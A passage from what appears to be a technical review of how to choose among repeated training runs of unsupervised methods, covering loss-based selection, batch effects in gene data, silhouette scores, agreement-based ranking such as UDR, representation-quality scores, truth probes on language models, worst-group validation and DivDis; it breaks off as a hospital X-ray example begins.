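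*Depth-bounding is effective* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.39 between likelihood and accuracy across runs of one grammar-learning method (p = 0.007, which implies roughly 45 to 50 runs). If both quantities are roughly normal, the highest-likelihood run of ten would on average be 0.6 standard deviations more accurate than a run picked at random. The paper calls likelihood noisy and unreliable but good enough for a preliminary choice, and cites three earlier studies that found little or no correlation for other methods. Restarts therefore seem to help somewhat with this method, but far less than with ciphers.

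### Choosing the most clear-cut clustering

Researchers can select a run by part of its loss instead of the whole. In *Joint Optimization of an Autoencoder for Clustering and Embedding*, Boubekki, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2020) trained a network that compresses each item and estimates its probability of belonging to each cluster. The loss combines reconstruction errors with several other terms, including a sparsity term that is lowest when the network assigns each item to a single cluster with certainty.

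Boubekki and colleagues avoided selecting runs by total loss because the reconstruction errors might outweigh the clarity of the clusters. They also warned that selecting by sparsity alone might always pick the most degenerate clustering. For example, a run that puts every item in the same cluster with certainty has a perfect sparsity score. Their criterion therefore also uses the positions of the cluster centres. In the full network, however, the loss pushes these centres to length 1 and to right angles with one another. When the centres meet these conditions exactly, the criterion reduces to sparsity alone.

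The network was run 20 times on each of eight datasets, from random starting weights and again from weights pretrained to reconstruct the data. The table gives the adjusted Rand index, multiplied by 100, for the average, selected and best runs.

| Dataset | Random: average | Random: selected | Random: best | Pretrained: average | Pretrained: selected | Pretrained: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
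| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 77.9 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 79.4 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Clothing pictures | 43.7 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 43.1 | 37.3 | 48.4 |
| Handwritten digits (USPS) | 55.1 | 55.4 | 60.6 | 69.7 | 61.0 | 80.3 |
| Small colour photographs | 4.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| News articles | 42.9 | 36.7 | 62.7 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| Newsgroup messages | 31.5 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 16.8 | 14.6 | 21.2 |
| Gene activity in cells | 73.1 | 72.8 | 85.6 | 82.3 | 79.9 | 86.9 |
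| Pen movements for digits | 64.0 | 64.6 | 69.5 | 65.5 | 66.3 | 70.5 |

With random starts, the selected run beat the average on six of the eight datasets and was 1.9 points better on average across all eight. With pretrained weights, it beat the average on only three and was 2.2 points worse on average. Overall, the criterion did about as well as picking a run at random. Boubekki and colleagues conclude that it filters out the worst runs, but on the USPS digits with pretrained weights, the selected run was almost nine points below the average. The study does not directly test the lowest-loss rule, because they did not report the results of choosing by total loss.

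Pretraining also limited what any selection rule could achieve. On MNIST, the pretrained network began with fours and nines in one group, and further training barely moved the cluster centres. Even the best of its 20 runs did not separate the two digits properly, while the best run from random weights did.

### Clusters that follow the laboratory

In biology, the most prominent groups in a dataset often come from how the samples were handled. When researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes, samples processed together tend to share technical quirks, known as batch effects. *Meta-analysis of Liver and Heart Transcriptomic Data for Functional Annotation Transfer* describes clustering many mouse and rat experiments by gene activity. Most experiments from the same series clustered together, including cases and their controls, which a medical researcher would usually want to tell apart.

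In a well-known and disputed study of 13 tissues from humans and mice, the Mouse ENCODE Consortium reported that gene activity grouped the samples by species more than by tissue, so that a mouse liver resembled other mouse organs more than it resembled a human liver. Gilad and Mizrahi-Man (2015), in *A reanalysis of mouse ENCODE comparative gene expression data*, worked out from the sequencing files that the laboratory had processed the 26 samples in five batches, only one of which contained both species.

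They first used PCA to reproduce the grouping by species. After they corrected for batch, the samples grouped largely by tissue, and none of the first five components, which together covered 56% of the variation, separated the species. PCA has an exact solution, so restarts could not have exposed the problem. The unwanted split was the wider one, as with the two cameras in the four-group example.

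Species and batch coincided almost completely, so correcting for batch also removes some real differences between species. *Meta-analysis of RNA-seq expression data across species, tissues and studies* avoids this problem by comparing only samples from different studies, whose similarities can't come from a shared batch. Samples matched by tissue at least 90% of the time for most combinations of studies, and 70% to 80% of the time for combinations that included one dataset. This supports the reanalysis without relying on its correction.

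### Scoring the removal of batch effects

Biologists now have many methods for combining data from different batches, and they need a way to choose among the results. A common choice is the silhouette score, originally a measure of how tight and well separated clusters are. For a given cell, let a be its average distance to the other cells in its own cluster and b its average distance to the cells in the nearest other cluster. The score is

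s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A value of s near 1 means that the clusters are well separated, and a value near 0 means that they overlap. To check for batch effects, researchers treat each batch as a cluster, usually within one cell type at a time, and hope for values near 0. They then subtract the absolute value of s from 1 so that higher is better.

*Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* (Rautenstrauch and Ohler, 2025) shows that this can fail because b depends only on the nearest other batch. Suppose four batches form two pairs. The average distance between cells is 1 within a pair, whether or not they share a batch, and 10 between pairs. Then a and b are both 1, s is 0 and the result is a perfect 1, despite the large gap between the pairs. Averaging over all three other batches instead gives b = (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7. Then s is 6/7, and the result falls to 0.14.

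Rautenstrauch and Ohler found the same problem in real data. They took bone marrow cells from four donors at two sites and compared versions of the data with increasingly thorough batch correction. The usual score ranked the versions incorrectly and even gave higher scores to versions with stronger batch effects. It reversed the correct order on an atlas of breast cells from 82 donors, and gave the right order on a lung atlas but with only small differences. Their corrected score ranked the versions correctly on all three datasets. These comparisons cover only a few versions of each dataset, and the versions differ in method rather than seed. Rautenstrauch and Ohler also found 66 papers in Nature Portfolio journals alone that had used silhouette scores to judge batch removal.

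The corrected score has only partly replaced the older kind. *CellMSA* (2026) uses the corrected score, but *Confounder-Aware Feature Correction for Single-Cell Batch Integration* (2026) still lists the older kind among the 13 measures in a public benchmark.

Another of those measures, the drop in how much variation batch explains after correction, has a more basic flaw. *VampPrior Unleashed* (2026) points out that random numbers get a nearly perfect result, because batch explains almost none of their variation. The standard overall score provides some protection, since 60% of it depends on preserving biological differences. But this measure varied so much between methods that it largely determined their ranking on batch removal, so the paper leaves it out.

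### Why benchmarks favour the rule

The image studies probably make the lowest-loss rule look more reliable than it would be on new data. People built their datasets around classes that anyone can see. MNIST, for instance, contains one white digit per picture, centred on a black background. The researchers also usually give the method the number of classes. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that almost all such methods also assume classes of similar size, which may not be true in practice.

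The design process adds to this advantage. When colour or neighbouring digits spoiled the clusters, Monnier and colleagues could see what had gone wrong and change the method. Someone with unfamiliar data may not recognise the confounder, as the dispute over mouse and human tissues shows.

High accuracy on one set of labels also gives little reason to expect high accuracy on another. For example, the lowest-loss run on MNIST would probably not help a historian group the digits by writer, because differences between writers are likely to be much smaller than differences between digits.

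## Choosing a run without labels

A user who distrusts the loss and has no labels can still compare the runs with one another and keep one that closely resembles the others.

### Ranking models by agreement

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, turned this idea into Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR). It ranks the kind of image models that Locatello and colleagues had studied, in four steps:

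1. Train a method at several settings, with many seeds for each setting.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same setting but a different seed.
3. Measure how well the learned variables of each pair match.
4. Give each model the median of its match scores.

UDR scores a pair of models by computing the similarity between every variable in one and every variable in the other. It ignores the sign of each similarity, because one model may record brightness from dark to light and the other from light to dark. It also skips variables that carry almost no information. For each remaining variable, it divides the square of its highest similarity by the sum of its similarities, then averages the results over both models.

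Suppose two models each learn two variables from pictures whose size and brightness vary independently. If both models keep size and brightness apart, each variable has a similarity of 1 with one variable in the other model and 0 with the other, so the score is 1. If one model mixes the two through the 45-degree rotation described earlier, all the similarities are 0.71. Each variable then contributes 0.71²/(0.71 + 0.71), and the score falls to 0.35. But if both models mix size and brightness through the same rotation, the score is 1 again.

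UDR therefore works only if good runs resemble one another and bad runs differ. Duan and colleagues state this premise by adapting the opening of *Anna Karenina*: disentangled representations are all alike, while every entangled one is entangled in its own way. To explain why good runs should be alike, they rely on a theory by Rolinek and colleagues, who argue that training makes these models behave locally like PCA and separate factors by how much each one changes the picture. Moving an object usually changes more pixels than resizing it, so different seeds should arrive at the same variables. Rolinek and colleagues had checked this theory on only one of the six methods. For the claim that bad runs differ, Duan and colleagues rely mainly on experiments in which networks with different seeds learned different representations.

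Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, covering six methods, six settings of each, 50 seeds and three datasets. On the two datasets with fully known factors, UDR's ranking of the models had an average correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from four label-based metrics. Comparing each model with models from all settings raised this to 0.60, close to the label-based metrics' average correlation of 0.67 with one another. In one test, the correlation was 0.51 with only five comparisons per model and 0.61 with 45.

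This is much better than the loss-like scores, for which Locatello and colleagues had found no clear pattern. However, the rankings pool models with different settings, so some of the correlation may come from differences in quality between settings. The correlation could be lower among runs that differ only in seed, which are the runs a user chooses from after a batch of restarts.

UDR is also biased towards incomplete models. Duan and colleagues found that models that learned only some of the factors often scored higher than models that learned all of them. A run that cleanly separates horizontal from vertical position but ignores shape could therefore score higher than the run a user wants.

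### Two cases with the same number of bad runs

Whether we can find a faithful run by measuring agreement between runs can depend entirely on whether the bad runs agree with each other. Suppose three of nine runs are faithful, and we score each run by its average adjusted Rand index with the other eight.

In the first case, nine runs fit a two-component mixture to 100 points from two equal clouds. Three runs recover the clouds. Each of the other six fits a narrow component to a different pair of neighbouring points and groups the remaining 98 together. The adjusted Rand index is −0.02 between any two of these six, and about 0 between any of them and one of the first three.

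In the second case, k-means splits the four groups of points from earlier. Three runs split them by class and six by camera, the proportion expected from plain random starts. The six camera runs are identical, and the index between any of them and a class run is about 0.

| How the six spurious runs behave | Average agreement of a faithful run | Average agreement of a spurious run |
|---|---|---|
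| Each isolates a different pair of points | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| All split the points by camera | 0.25 | 0.63 |

Choosing the run with the lowest loss can give a spurious run in either case. Choosing by agreement gives a faithful run in the first case and a spurious one in the second.

The choice of agreement measure also matters. If we count the points that two runs group in the same way, two of the pair-isolating runs agree on 96 of 100 points, because both put nearly all the points in one group. By this measure, the spurious runs average 80% agreement and the faithful ones 64%, so we would pick a spurious run even in the first case.

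Using the median instead of the mean would also cause problems there. Most of a faithful run's eight comparisons are with spurious runs, so its median is about 0, almost the same as a spurious run's. Duan and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, the "herd effect", in which UDR can't detect a single good model among bad ones.

Real probes have produced something like the second case. On one dataset, Fry and colleagues' CCS probes were nearly identical but barely better than chance. Nearly all of Farquhar and colleagues' probes on Chinchilla followed Alice's stated opinion.

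### Consistent or correct?

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, give the two properties separate names. A method is statistically identifiable if its best solutions agree with one another, and structurally identifiable if they match the hidden factors that produced the data. In symbols, let f and f′ be any two representations with the lowest possible loss on unlimited data, and let u be the hidden factors. The conditions are

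statistical: ‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε for some simple transformation h

structural: ‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε for some simple transformation h

Here h might be a rotation or a reordering of the variables, and ε is a tolerance. If rotations bring two representations within ε of u, then another rotation brings them within 2ε of each other, so structural identifiability with tolerance ε implies statistical identifiability with tolerance 2ε. The reverse does not hold. For example, the replacement for CCS that uses no random seed returns the same direction every time, but on COPA that direction tracked sentiment.

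Agreement between runs implies correctness only under certain assumptions about the data. Nelson and colleagues prove that if an autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly, independent component analysis (ICA) of its learned variables nearly recovers the hidden factors, up to their order and signs. This requires that the factors be independent and not normally distributed, and that the process that turns them into data not stretch or shrink distances too much. Users can test agreement by retraining, but they can't fully check assumptions about factors they have never observed. Even when the assumptions hold, ICA may return one variable for the class and another for the camera, and the user must still work out which is which.

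Nelson and colleagues tried the approach on a large model for microscope images of cells. They trained a classifier on the model's representations to predict whether researchers had disrupted a particular gene, then tested it on plates of cells it had not seen. For the gene MTOR, the AUROC was 0.663 with the original variables, 0.679 after rescaling and a random rotation, and 0.705 after rescaling and ICA. ICA apparently made it easier for the classifier to ignore differences between plates, but training the classifier to select the useful variables still required labels.

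They also show that how much two runs agree depends on the transformations allowed. For two copies of the language model Pythia-160M trained with different seeds, the average mismatch was 0.219 after the best one-to-one matching of variables and 0.131 after the best linear transformation. A method like UDR, which looks for one-to-one matches, can therefore underestimate how much information two runs share.

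### Agreement on language-model activations

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) later applied UDR to language models in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. They trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder on differences between the activations for two texts. They used UDR to choose the learning rate and the limit on sparsity, because a model with a higher reconstruction error may separate the concepts better. For each setting, they trained models with five seeds and took the median agreement over the ten pairs.

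They still used the loss, since they considered only settings with reasonably low reconstruction error. On the two datasets they plot, settings with more agreement between seeds typically matched the known concepts better. This supports using agreement to choose settings, but it doesn't test whether agreement identifies the best of the five seeds.

Their measure of agreement, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs up variables and averages the correlations, so it can be high by chance when there are many variables and few examples. According to *Who Guards the Guardians?*, by Joshi and colleagues, the score for random numbers unrelated to the true factors grows roughly as √(2 log m / n) for m variables and n examples. With 2,304 variables and 150 examples, about the size of the smaller datasets in the sparse shift study, this is 0.32. Chance raises the score of every setting, so the ranking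 of settings may still hold, but moderate agreement is weak evidence that two runs found the same concepts.

### Solutions that depend on a few points

A user can sometimes recognize a spurious mixture solution from a single run, because its lower loss comes from a few points. Limiting the ratio of the components' widths excludes such solutions in advance. In *Root selection in normal mixture models*, Seo and Kim (2012) instead search without restrictions and then choose among the solutions.

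For each local maximum, Seo and Kim's method removes the k points with the largest log-likelihood terms and adds up the terms of the remaining points. The user keeps the solution with the highest total. Seo and Kim prove that the method chooses the right solution as the sample grows, and their simulations show a much lower risk of choosing a spurious one.

In the earlier sample of 100 points from a standard normal distribution, for example, a component fitted to two neighbouring points near 0 raised the log-likelihood by 6.5 at those points and lowered it by 2.0 at the other 98.

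| Points removed (k) | Spurious solution's log-likelihood minus the true distribution's |
|---|---|
| 0 | +4.5 |
| 1 | +1.2 |
| 2 | −2.0 |

Removing one point is not enough, because the narrow component still lowers the loss on the other point. But a large k can remove a small real group, so the user has to decide how small a group could plausibly be.

This method also makes extra restarts useful again, because they give the correct solution more chances to appear among the candidates. The method can choose only among solutions the search has found, so, as *Constrained maximum likelihood estimation of clusterwise linear regression models* (2018) points out, its success depends on finding as many as possible.

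Kim and Seo (2014) show in *Assessment of the number of components in Gaussian mixture models* that spurious maxima distort the usual criteria for choosing how many components to fit as well. They propose a related method that also removes influential points.

Another option is to fit by likelihood but choose among the runs with a different measure. Wichitchan's *Selected Inference about Mixture Models* compares the share of points each solution predicts below each value, its cumulative distribution, with the share in the data. Of the measures tested, the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which averages the squared gap between the two shares, worked best overall. A component with 2% of the weight can change the predicted share by at most two percentage points, however narrow it is.

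These methods target coincidences between a few points, so they give little protection against a confounder. In the four-group example, every point is at a squared distance of 1 from its centre under the camera split and 9 under the class split. The camera split still has the lower loss whichever points the user removes.

### Combining probes instead of choosing one

A user can also avoid choosing by combining many probes. Canavan and colleagues hoped that even if the most prominent feature was the wrong one, a large enough collection of probes would include the right one. They combined 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or the leading PCA components, and tried two ways of weighting them.

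The consensus method needs no labels. It adds the probes one at a time and compares each new probe's answers with those of the current combination. If they agree on more than half of the training examples, the probe gets a weight of 1. Otherwise it gets −1, which reverses its answers and keeps the probes from cancelling each other out.

The other method uses labels from the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers. It gives more weight to probes that do better on that task. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one with an AUROC of 0.5.

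Combinations of PCA probes were the only methods that did not mostly follow political leaning when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. But on the news comments, they failed like most other methods and tracked toxicity about as much as, or more than, sexual explicitness.

The reason PCA combinations did better on the political statements is not obvious. The scores of different principal components are uncorrelated on the training data, so a new component should agree with the current combination on roughly half the examples. Small, accidental differences could determine whether the consensus method reverses the new component. Canavan and colleagues also tried rescaling the probes to keep the most variable ones from dominating, but this lowered performance on the maths problems with a professor's answer.

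Averaging reliably removes only errors that differ between probes. Suppose every probe's score responds to political leaning twice as strongly as to truth and contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging 100 probes reduces the noise to 0.5, but the result still responds twice as strongly to political leaning as to truth.

The confidence of the answers gave no warning either. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give the maths solutions extreme scores and the value judgements intermediate ones. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences among the maths solutions. This share would be 50% if a method scored both kinds of text the same way, and close to 100% if it were uncertain only about the value judgements. No unsupervised or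 easy-task method, including the combinations, reached 60%.

### Scores for the shape of a representation

Some scores need only one run, because they measure how its representations are spread out. A common failure in training image encoders without labels is dimensional collapse, in which the vectors vary along only a few directions. *RankMe* (2022) estimates how many directions an encoder uses. It takes the singular values of the table of vectors, which measure the spread along each direction, and divides them by their sum to get shares pᵢ. The score is

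RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equal shares give a score of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.18, which indicates a near collapse. In RankMe's original trials, using it to choose an encoder's settings was competitive with using labels.

Those trials do not establish that such a score is a better guide than the loss. *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) makes this point about a speech version of RankMe. The score had tracked performance on later tasks, but its developers had not reported how well the training loss tracked it.

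A broader test gave weaker results. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compared several scores on 260 image models. The table shows the scores' rank correlations with the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each model's output.

| Dataset | RankMe | RankMe divided by vector length | Intrinsic dimension |
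|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 0.24 | −0.14 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.22 | −0.05 | −0.63 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 0.38 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 (flower species) | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.76 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 0.46 | 0.01 | −0.18 |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 0.42 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

RankMe's correlations are modest, and they vanish or reverse when the score is divided by the number of entries in each model's vectors. RankMe may therefore appear to work largely because models with longer vectors tend to be better. Restarts of one model all have vectors of the same length, so this tendency would not help in choosing among them.

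Intrinsic dimension was the most reliable score, and lower values were associated with higher accuracy. It estimates how many coordinates are needed to specify a position locally among the vectors, even if they lie on a curved surface. It is calculated from each vector's distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by its distance to its nearest. The estimate is one divided by the average natural logarithm of these ratios. If the second neighbour is always 10% further away than the first, the estimate is 10.5, and if it is always twice as far, the estimate is 1.4.

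Neither score measures whether an encoder records the information a user needs. An encoder that records shape, colour and camera may have a higher RankMe than one that records shape alone, even if the extra information is useless. Intrinsic dimension has the opposite bias and would tend to favour an encoder that records only colour over one that also records shape.

The comparison is also a limited test of RankMe. Arputharaj and colleagues computed RankMe on the output that users normally keep, whereas the original method uses the output of an extra network that developers usually discard after training. The 260 models also differ in architecture and training method, which affected how reliable every score was, so the correlations may not hold for runs of a single model that differ only in their seed.

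Researchers still use RankMe where earlier tests give them some reason to trust it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses it to compare how well models of tissue images handle different magnifications, citing benchmarks in the same field where higher RankMe scores were associated with better performance. Although RankMe can be computed without labels, those benchmarks needed them.

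## Choosing a run with labels or interventions

A user can often find out whether the runs are right by checking a few answers, provided they check the right cases. They can't determine this from scores computed without labels.

### How many labels settle a choice?

Suppose a user has two runs that answer yes/no questions. The faithful run is right 90% of the time and the spurious one 50%, and their errors are independent. The user looks up the answers to some random questions and keeps the run that got more of them right.

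| Labelled questions | Chance that the spurious run wins or ties |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 20 | 0.2% |

A shortcut that is unrelated to the truth, like a planted distractor, has an accuracy of 50%. In real data, a shortcut usually agrees with the truth most of the time, which is why the run learned it. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the truth on 95% of questions, the spurious run follows it exactly, and the faithful run is always right. The two runs then give the same answer to 95% of the questions, and labels for those questions don't help the user choose between them. On average, only one in 20 randomly chosen questions is useful to label, and a random sample of 20 contains no useful question 36% of the time. But the user can find the questions on which the runs differ without any labels, and then labeling one of them is enough.

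Labelling disagreements can still go wrong if the faithful run makes mistakes of its own.

| Shortcut agrees with the truth | Faithful run's accuracy | Spurious run's accuracy | Runs disagree | Faithful run is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 90% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 95% of the time | 100% | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| 95% of the time | 90% | 95% | 14% | 32% |

In the last row, the spurious run is more accurate on these questions, so adding labels makes the user more likely to choose it. The user has to take questions from a source where the shortcut is less reliable, such as another hospital, or separately score the cases where the shortcut fails.

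### A hundred labelled pictures

Selecting models with a few labels worked well for disentangled image models, where the loss had been a poor guide. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained 23,040 models without labels, in batches of 36 with six seeds for each of six settings. They then chose the best model in each batch using 100 or 1,000 pictures labelled with the true value of every factor, such as size and position.

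Two disentanglement metrics, computed on only 100 labelled pictures, ranked the models in much the same order as most of the metrics did on 10,000 test pictures. A third metric needed 1,000 labels to do well. Reducing each factor to at most five values, or replacing 10% of the values with random ones, weakened the correlation between the rankings only slightly. Labelling just two of the factors weakened it more, but it remained high.

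The same labels were often more useful in training. With 100 labels, models that used most of them in the loss and the rest for selection beat models that used them only for selection in 70.5% of trials. That share was 67.5% with noisy labels and 50.0% when the labels covered only two factors. Retraining with the labels is therefore worth considering when it is possible.

### Scoring the worst group

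Another option is to judge each run by its worst-performing group. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier that relies on the background does badly on waterbirds over land. In the last row of the table above, the faithful run would score about 90% in every group, while the spurious run would score zero in any group where the shortcut fails.

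*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) collects earlier results for three training methods meant to resist shortcuts. The table gives accuracy on the worst group when researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy and when they chose them by average accuracy. In the face pictures, the task is to recognise hair colour and the shortcut is gender.

| Pictures and how settings were chosen | CVaR DRO | LfF | JTT |
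|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, by worst group | 75.9% | 78.0% | 86.7% |
| Birds, by average | 62.0% | 44.1% | 62.5% |
| Faces, by worst group | 64.4% | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| Faces, by average | 36.1% | 24.4% | 40.6% |

Choosing by average accuracy cost between 14 and 53 percentage points. These are choices among settings, and the gains could be smaller among seeds.

Worst-group selection requires labels for the shortcut as well as the class, and enough examples of the rare groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods on small datasets in which the shortcut matched the class 98% of the time. Their validation sets of 200 pictures had only two pictures in each rare group. If one run is right on 80% of such pictures and another on 50%, the worse run ties or wins 44% of the time when they are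 compared on two pictures. Delzer and Bender conclude that having so few rare-group examples makes model selection unreliable. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) reports a similar limit in simulations. Choosing settings by worst-group loss lowered that loss with 26,000 training points but could raise it with 260.

When the groups are unlabelled, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses the accuracy of the worst class instead. Whether this exposes a shortcut depends on how the shortcut feature is distributed across the classes. In one version of Delzer and Bender's datasets, 98% of one class lacks the feature and 98% of the other has it. A classifier that follows only that feature scores 98% on both classes, so worst-class accuracy doesn't reveal the shortcut. In their other version, half of the first class has the feature and 98% of the second lacks it.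 A classifier that follows only the feature then scores 50% on the first class.

### Holding out an environment

A user who has data from several hospitals or cameras can train on some of these environments and test on another. This requires labels for the task but not for the shortcut. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three ways of choosing among 20 settings for each training method on seven image datasets. One dataset contains coloured digits, and the link between colour and class differs in each environment. The methods include ordinary training and invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that relate to the class in the same way in every environment.

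| Validation data used to choose | Coloured digits, ordinary | Coloured digits, IRM | All seven datasets, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% |
| Taken from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% |

IRM showed a clear advantage on the coloured digits only when runs were chosen with labels from the test environment. Choosing runs by holding out training environments did worse than pooling them, mostly because of the coloured digits. On the other six datasets, the average difference for ordinary training was 0.8 points. Holding out an environment can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut changes there. If colour predicts the class in every training environment, a run that uses colour will still score well on the held-out one.

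Later attempts to improve the rule have not produced a reliable gain. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) uses two datasets to develop a rule for choosing among 64 settings. The rule keeps the 16 settings with the best pooled validation scores, then picks the one with the highest average accuracy on held-out environments after subtracting the standard deviation between environments. Zaveri then tested the fixed rule on 14 environments from two new datasets. The rule beat ordinary pooled validation in five and lost in nine, with an average gain of 0.1 points (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0). By design, its chosen setting always did at least as well as pooled validation's choice on the held-out training environments, but that success did not carry over reliably to the 14 test environments.

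Validation on the training environments may miss better models. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares models saved at different points of the same training run. In its most elaborate set-up, choosing a model by this validation achieved about 53% of the improvement possible with test labels in one setting and 26% in another.

### Training runs to disagree

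No selection rule helps if every run has learned the same shortcut. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads, that must all fit the labelled data but give different answers on other data. If all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass and all the camels on sand, one head can learn to recognise the animal and another the background. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert then shows which head recognises the animal.

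DivDis trains its heads so that their answers on unlabelled pictures are as close to statistically independent as possible. Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because a head could use the same feature as another head and give the opposite answers. After training, the user labels the pictures on which the heads disagree most and keeps the most accurate head.

Lee and colleagues tested this on bird pictures after removing every training example with a mismatched background, so bird and background predicted the label equally well. With two heads and 16 labels, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group. Using the same labelling step to choose between two independently trained networks reached only 36.0%, because the different seeds had not produced a network that relied on the bird.

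They also prove how many random labels are enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, when the best is more accurate than the next by Δ:

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

For a gap of 40 percentage points and a 1% risk of error, this bound gives 75 labels for two heads and 96 for ten, so extra candidates require few additional labels. The bound is conservative, since 20 labels were enough in the exact calculation for two runs. Smaller gaps require far more labels. At five points, two heads would need about 4,800 random labels.

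DivDis needs unlabelled data in which the shortcut and the correct label disagree. In chest X-rays, a drain fitted to treat a collapsed lung can serve as a shortcut for diagnosing it. Lee and colleagues chose the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which required knowing about the shortcut beforehand. The AUROC for patients without a drain rose only from 0.717 to 0.737. On the standard version of the face dataset, DivDis reached 55.0% on the worst group. This is better than the three methods in the earlier table when researchers chose their settings by average accuracy, but worse than all three when they chose them by worst-group accuracy.

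### Labels from an easier task

Sometimes nobody can label the hard task, so Canavan and colleagues tried their probe trained on easy, labelled number comparisons. They also trained a probe on a weighted sum of that supervised loss and the CCS loss for the unlabelled hard task. They hoped that CCS would find features that matter in the hard task and that the easy labels would rule out the wrong ones.

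| Test | Easy labels alone | Easy labels with CCS |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the factual accuracy of political statements | Mostly followed political leaning | Mostly followed political leaning |
| Judging whether comments are sexually explicit | Followed toxicity about as much or more | Followed toxicity about as much or more |
| Detecting malicious commands after training on 99% or 100% safe ones (Llama 3.1 70B) | AUROC of 0.87 | AUROC of at most 0.75 |

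On the commands, adding CCS made the probe depend on the skewed training examples again. On the political statements, the easy task may not have ruled out a probe that responds to both truth and political leaning, because such a probe can do well on number comparisons, which contain no politics. Using easy labels to choose among finished runs would have the same weakness.

Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed. If people cannot recognise the behaviour they want a probe to detect, they cannot measure the probe's accuracy, and may learn that it doesn't work only when it fails badly.

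### Changing the input

Interventions can expose a shortcut even when the correct labels are unknown. Replacing "Banana" with "Shed" at the end of a film review does not change the reviewer's opinion, so a probe whose output changes must be responding to the word. The opposite test is to rewrite a favourable review as an unfavourable one without changing the final word.

| What the probe follows | After changing the word | After changing the opinion |
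|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's opinion | Same answer | Different answer |
| The added word | Different answer | Same answer |
| Nothing (it always says yes) | Same answer | Same answer |

Both tests are necessary, because a probe that always outputs yes passes the first. For CCS, swapping the final "positive" for "negative" is not useful as the second test, because training pushes every probe, including those that track the added word, to give those two texts opposite outputs.

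Ong and colleagues applied a score based on the first test to pictures of objects in realistic scenes. The score measures how stable a learned variable stays when its own factor is fixed and other factors change. They did not use it on their pendulum pictures, because moving the pendulum should also move its shadow. Intervening on a supposed confounder is a fair test only if it doesn't change the property the model is meant to learn.

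Some confounders are much easier to change than others. Delzer and Bender added a watermark to one set of face pictures, and a watermark is easy to make fainter or darker. In another set the confounder was gender, which involves many features of a face at once. For such cases, researchers can use a counterfactual explainer, a program that looks for a minimal change to a picture that would reverse the classifier's answer. If that change alters the jaw but not the hair, the classifier is not using hair colour. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, the most consistently effective correction method added pictures altered in this way to the training data.

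Painting over a watermark might also change a model's answer because of the paint rather than the missing watermark, so a similar edit elsewhere in the picture is needed as a control. Interventions can test only the confounders that someone has thought of.

### Is it still unsupervised?

Researchers disagree about whether a method is still unsupervised if someone uses labels to choose its runs. Ong and colleagues chose their settings with the true factors to keep the selection problem out of their comparison, but still call their work a step towards unsupervised learning. Locatello and colleagues are stricter about choosing runs by eye, and write that "such supervision should be made explicit". Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz go further, treating selection as part of learning and a method without a selection rule as incomplete.

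The same issue arises for methods that claim to need no group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares several of these, but selects each method's final version by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. This treats the methods equally, but it does not show how well they would perform for a user without group labels.

Calling the whole procedure unsupervised would mislead a reader who has no labels if labels were used to choose the run. Picking one of ten runs conveys at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, whereas 20 yes/no labels can convey 20 bits. But if some of the ten runs follow the truth and the others follow a shortcut, the choice determines whether the result is useful. A more accurate description would cover each stage separately, for example "trained without labels, then chosen from ten runs with 40 labels".

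### A procedure for ten runs

Suppose a hospital has trained a classifier ten times to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Most of the positive examples in its archive show patients who already had a chest drain, but doctors will use the classifier on untreated patients. The figures below are invented.

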